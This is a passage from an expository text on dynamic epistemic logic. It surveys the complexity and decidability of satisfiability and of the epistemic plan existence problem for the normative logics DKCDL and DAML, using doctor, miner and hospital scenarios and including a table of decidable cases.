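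How fast the number of histories grows depends heavily on which events can recur unnoticed. In the doctor's case, Sam's illness, Ann's message and the treatment happen at most once each, so the number grows slowly, from 516 after ten ticks to 500,151 after a hundred. The foreman's whispers can recur, so each world with the miners in A becomes more than a billion worlds after thirty opportunities to whisper.

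Epistemic logic can avoid this for a single agent in S5 by merging worlds with the same facts, because the agent can't tell them apart and her knowledge doesn't depend on how many there are. DAML's averages do depend on the number of copies, but it could merge them and keep a count for each merged world. This works as long as the copies behave alike in all later events, which they don't if a later precondition mentions what the deputy knows.

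To find out whether a set of rules is consistent, we need to solve a different problem, satisfiability, which is whether a formula is true in at least one model. Aucher and Schwarzentruber proved that this problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which roughly means that it takes exponential time even for a computer that can guess solutions and only has to check them. Their hardness proof uses an operator for choosing between events, which DKCDL and DAML lack, and they left the S5 case open. For DKCDL with a chain of norms, the translation into epistemic logic guarantees that an algorithm exists, but DAML has no such guarantee until someone completes the reduction.

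Adding an operator for "after any number of repetitions" makes satisfiability undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Joseph Miller and Lawrence Moss showed in 2005 that this holds even when the only actions are public announcements. Their result matters for Pacuit and colleagues' duties, which depend on infinite continuations, because an operator that covers all later stages works much like one for repetition.

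### Finding a sequence

So far the sequence of events has been given. Suppose instead that Ann wants to know whether any series of messages would give Uma a duty to treat Sam while keeping Rebecca uninformed. This is an instance of the plan existence problem, which is to decide, given a starting model, a set of events and a goal formula, whether there is a sequence of these events after which the goal is true. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen showed in 2011 that the problem is undecidable in general. According to Bolander's *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), it is undecidable even with only two agents and events that change no facts.

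Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, settled a case that had been open for years by showing that the problem remains undecidable if, in addition, preconditions never contain one knowledge operator inside another. The proof reduces a puzzle by Emil Post to the plan existence problem. Given a set of blocks, each with one string of digits on top and another below, the task is to decide whether we can line up blocks, using each as often as we like, so that the top and bottom rows read the same. We can with the blocks 0 over 01 and 10 over 0, because in that order both rows read 010. No algorithm solves the puzzle for every set of blocks.

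In Achilleos's construction, the epistemic model contains two chains of worlds, one for each row. In the first stage of a plan, each event adds a block by lengthening both chains. In the second stage, events remove matching digits from the ends of the two chains. The goal is to empty both chains, so a plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The decidable cases restrict the events further. Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber (2019), in *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, collect several of them.

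| Events allowed | Does a plan exist? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions about knowledge (no nesting), no change of facts, two or more agents | undecidable | Achilleos |
| Preconditions and postconditions about plain facts only | decidable | Maubert and colleagues |
| Preconditions about plain facts, no change of facts | PSPACE-complete | *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* |
| Public events that may change facts | PSPACE-complete | Maubert and colleagues |
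| Public announcements | NP-complete | Maubert and colleagues |
| As in the first row, but with a single agent in S5 | NP-complete | Achilleos |

(NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.)

For DKCDL these results carry over to goals that contain duties, because each duty can be rewritten as a formula about knowledge. In all three scenarios of Grossi and colleagues, the preconditions and postconditions concern plain facts, so an algorithm can decide whether some sequence of such events leads to a given duty. This too is an inference. The known upper limits on the running time are enormous. For DAML the results cover only goals about knowledge, because an expectation atom can't be rewritten in this way.

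Achilleos mentions two other ways to make planning decidable. One is to limit the length of the plan. With four events and a deadline of ten ticks, there are at most 4¹⁰ sequences to try, about a million. Without a deadline, a hospital might have a duty to ensure, using any number of messages, that certain people know certain things and others don't, and there would be no general method for determining whether this is possible.

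The other way is to use events whose preconditions exclude each other. Each world then satisfies at most one precondition, so the model can't grow. The rescuer's three actions at the mine meet this condition because her six worlds divide into three pairs, one for each action. Bethany's actions don't, because a world with an allergy satisfies the preconditions for both telling Alice and staying silent.

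Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, restrict the agents' knowledge instead. They add the axiom K_iK_jφ → K_jK_iφ to S5 and admit only plans that never violate it. The axiom limits the size of the models, which makes planning decidable. But it rules out some ordinary situations. Suppose Ann leaves a note at Uma's door and Uma reads it. Uma knows that Ann knows Sam is ill, but Ann can't be sure that Uma has seen the note, so she doesn't know that Uma knows. The axiom excludes this case, although we might want to say that Ann ought to go back and check. Burigana and colleagues recommend the axiom for cooperative settings, where agents act and communicate in plain view of each other.

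Planning is harder still for several agents who each act on their own information. Maubert and colleagues ask whether a group can reach a goal whatever the other players do. This question is undecidable for a group of two, even when events concern only plain facts. It is decidable if all events are public. It is also decidable if events concern only plain facts and the group's members can be ordered so that each knows at least as much as the next. Ann and Rebecca would meet the ordering condition if Ann knew everything that Rebecca knows.
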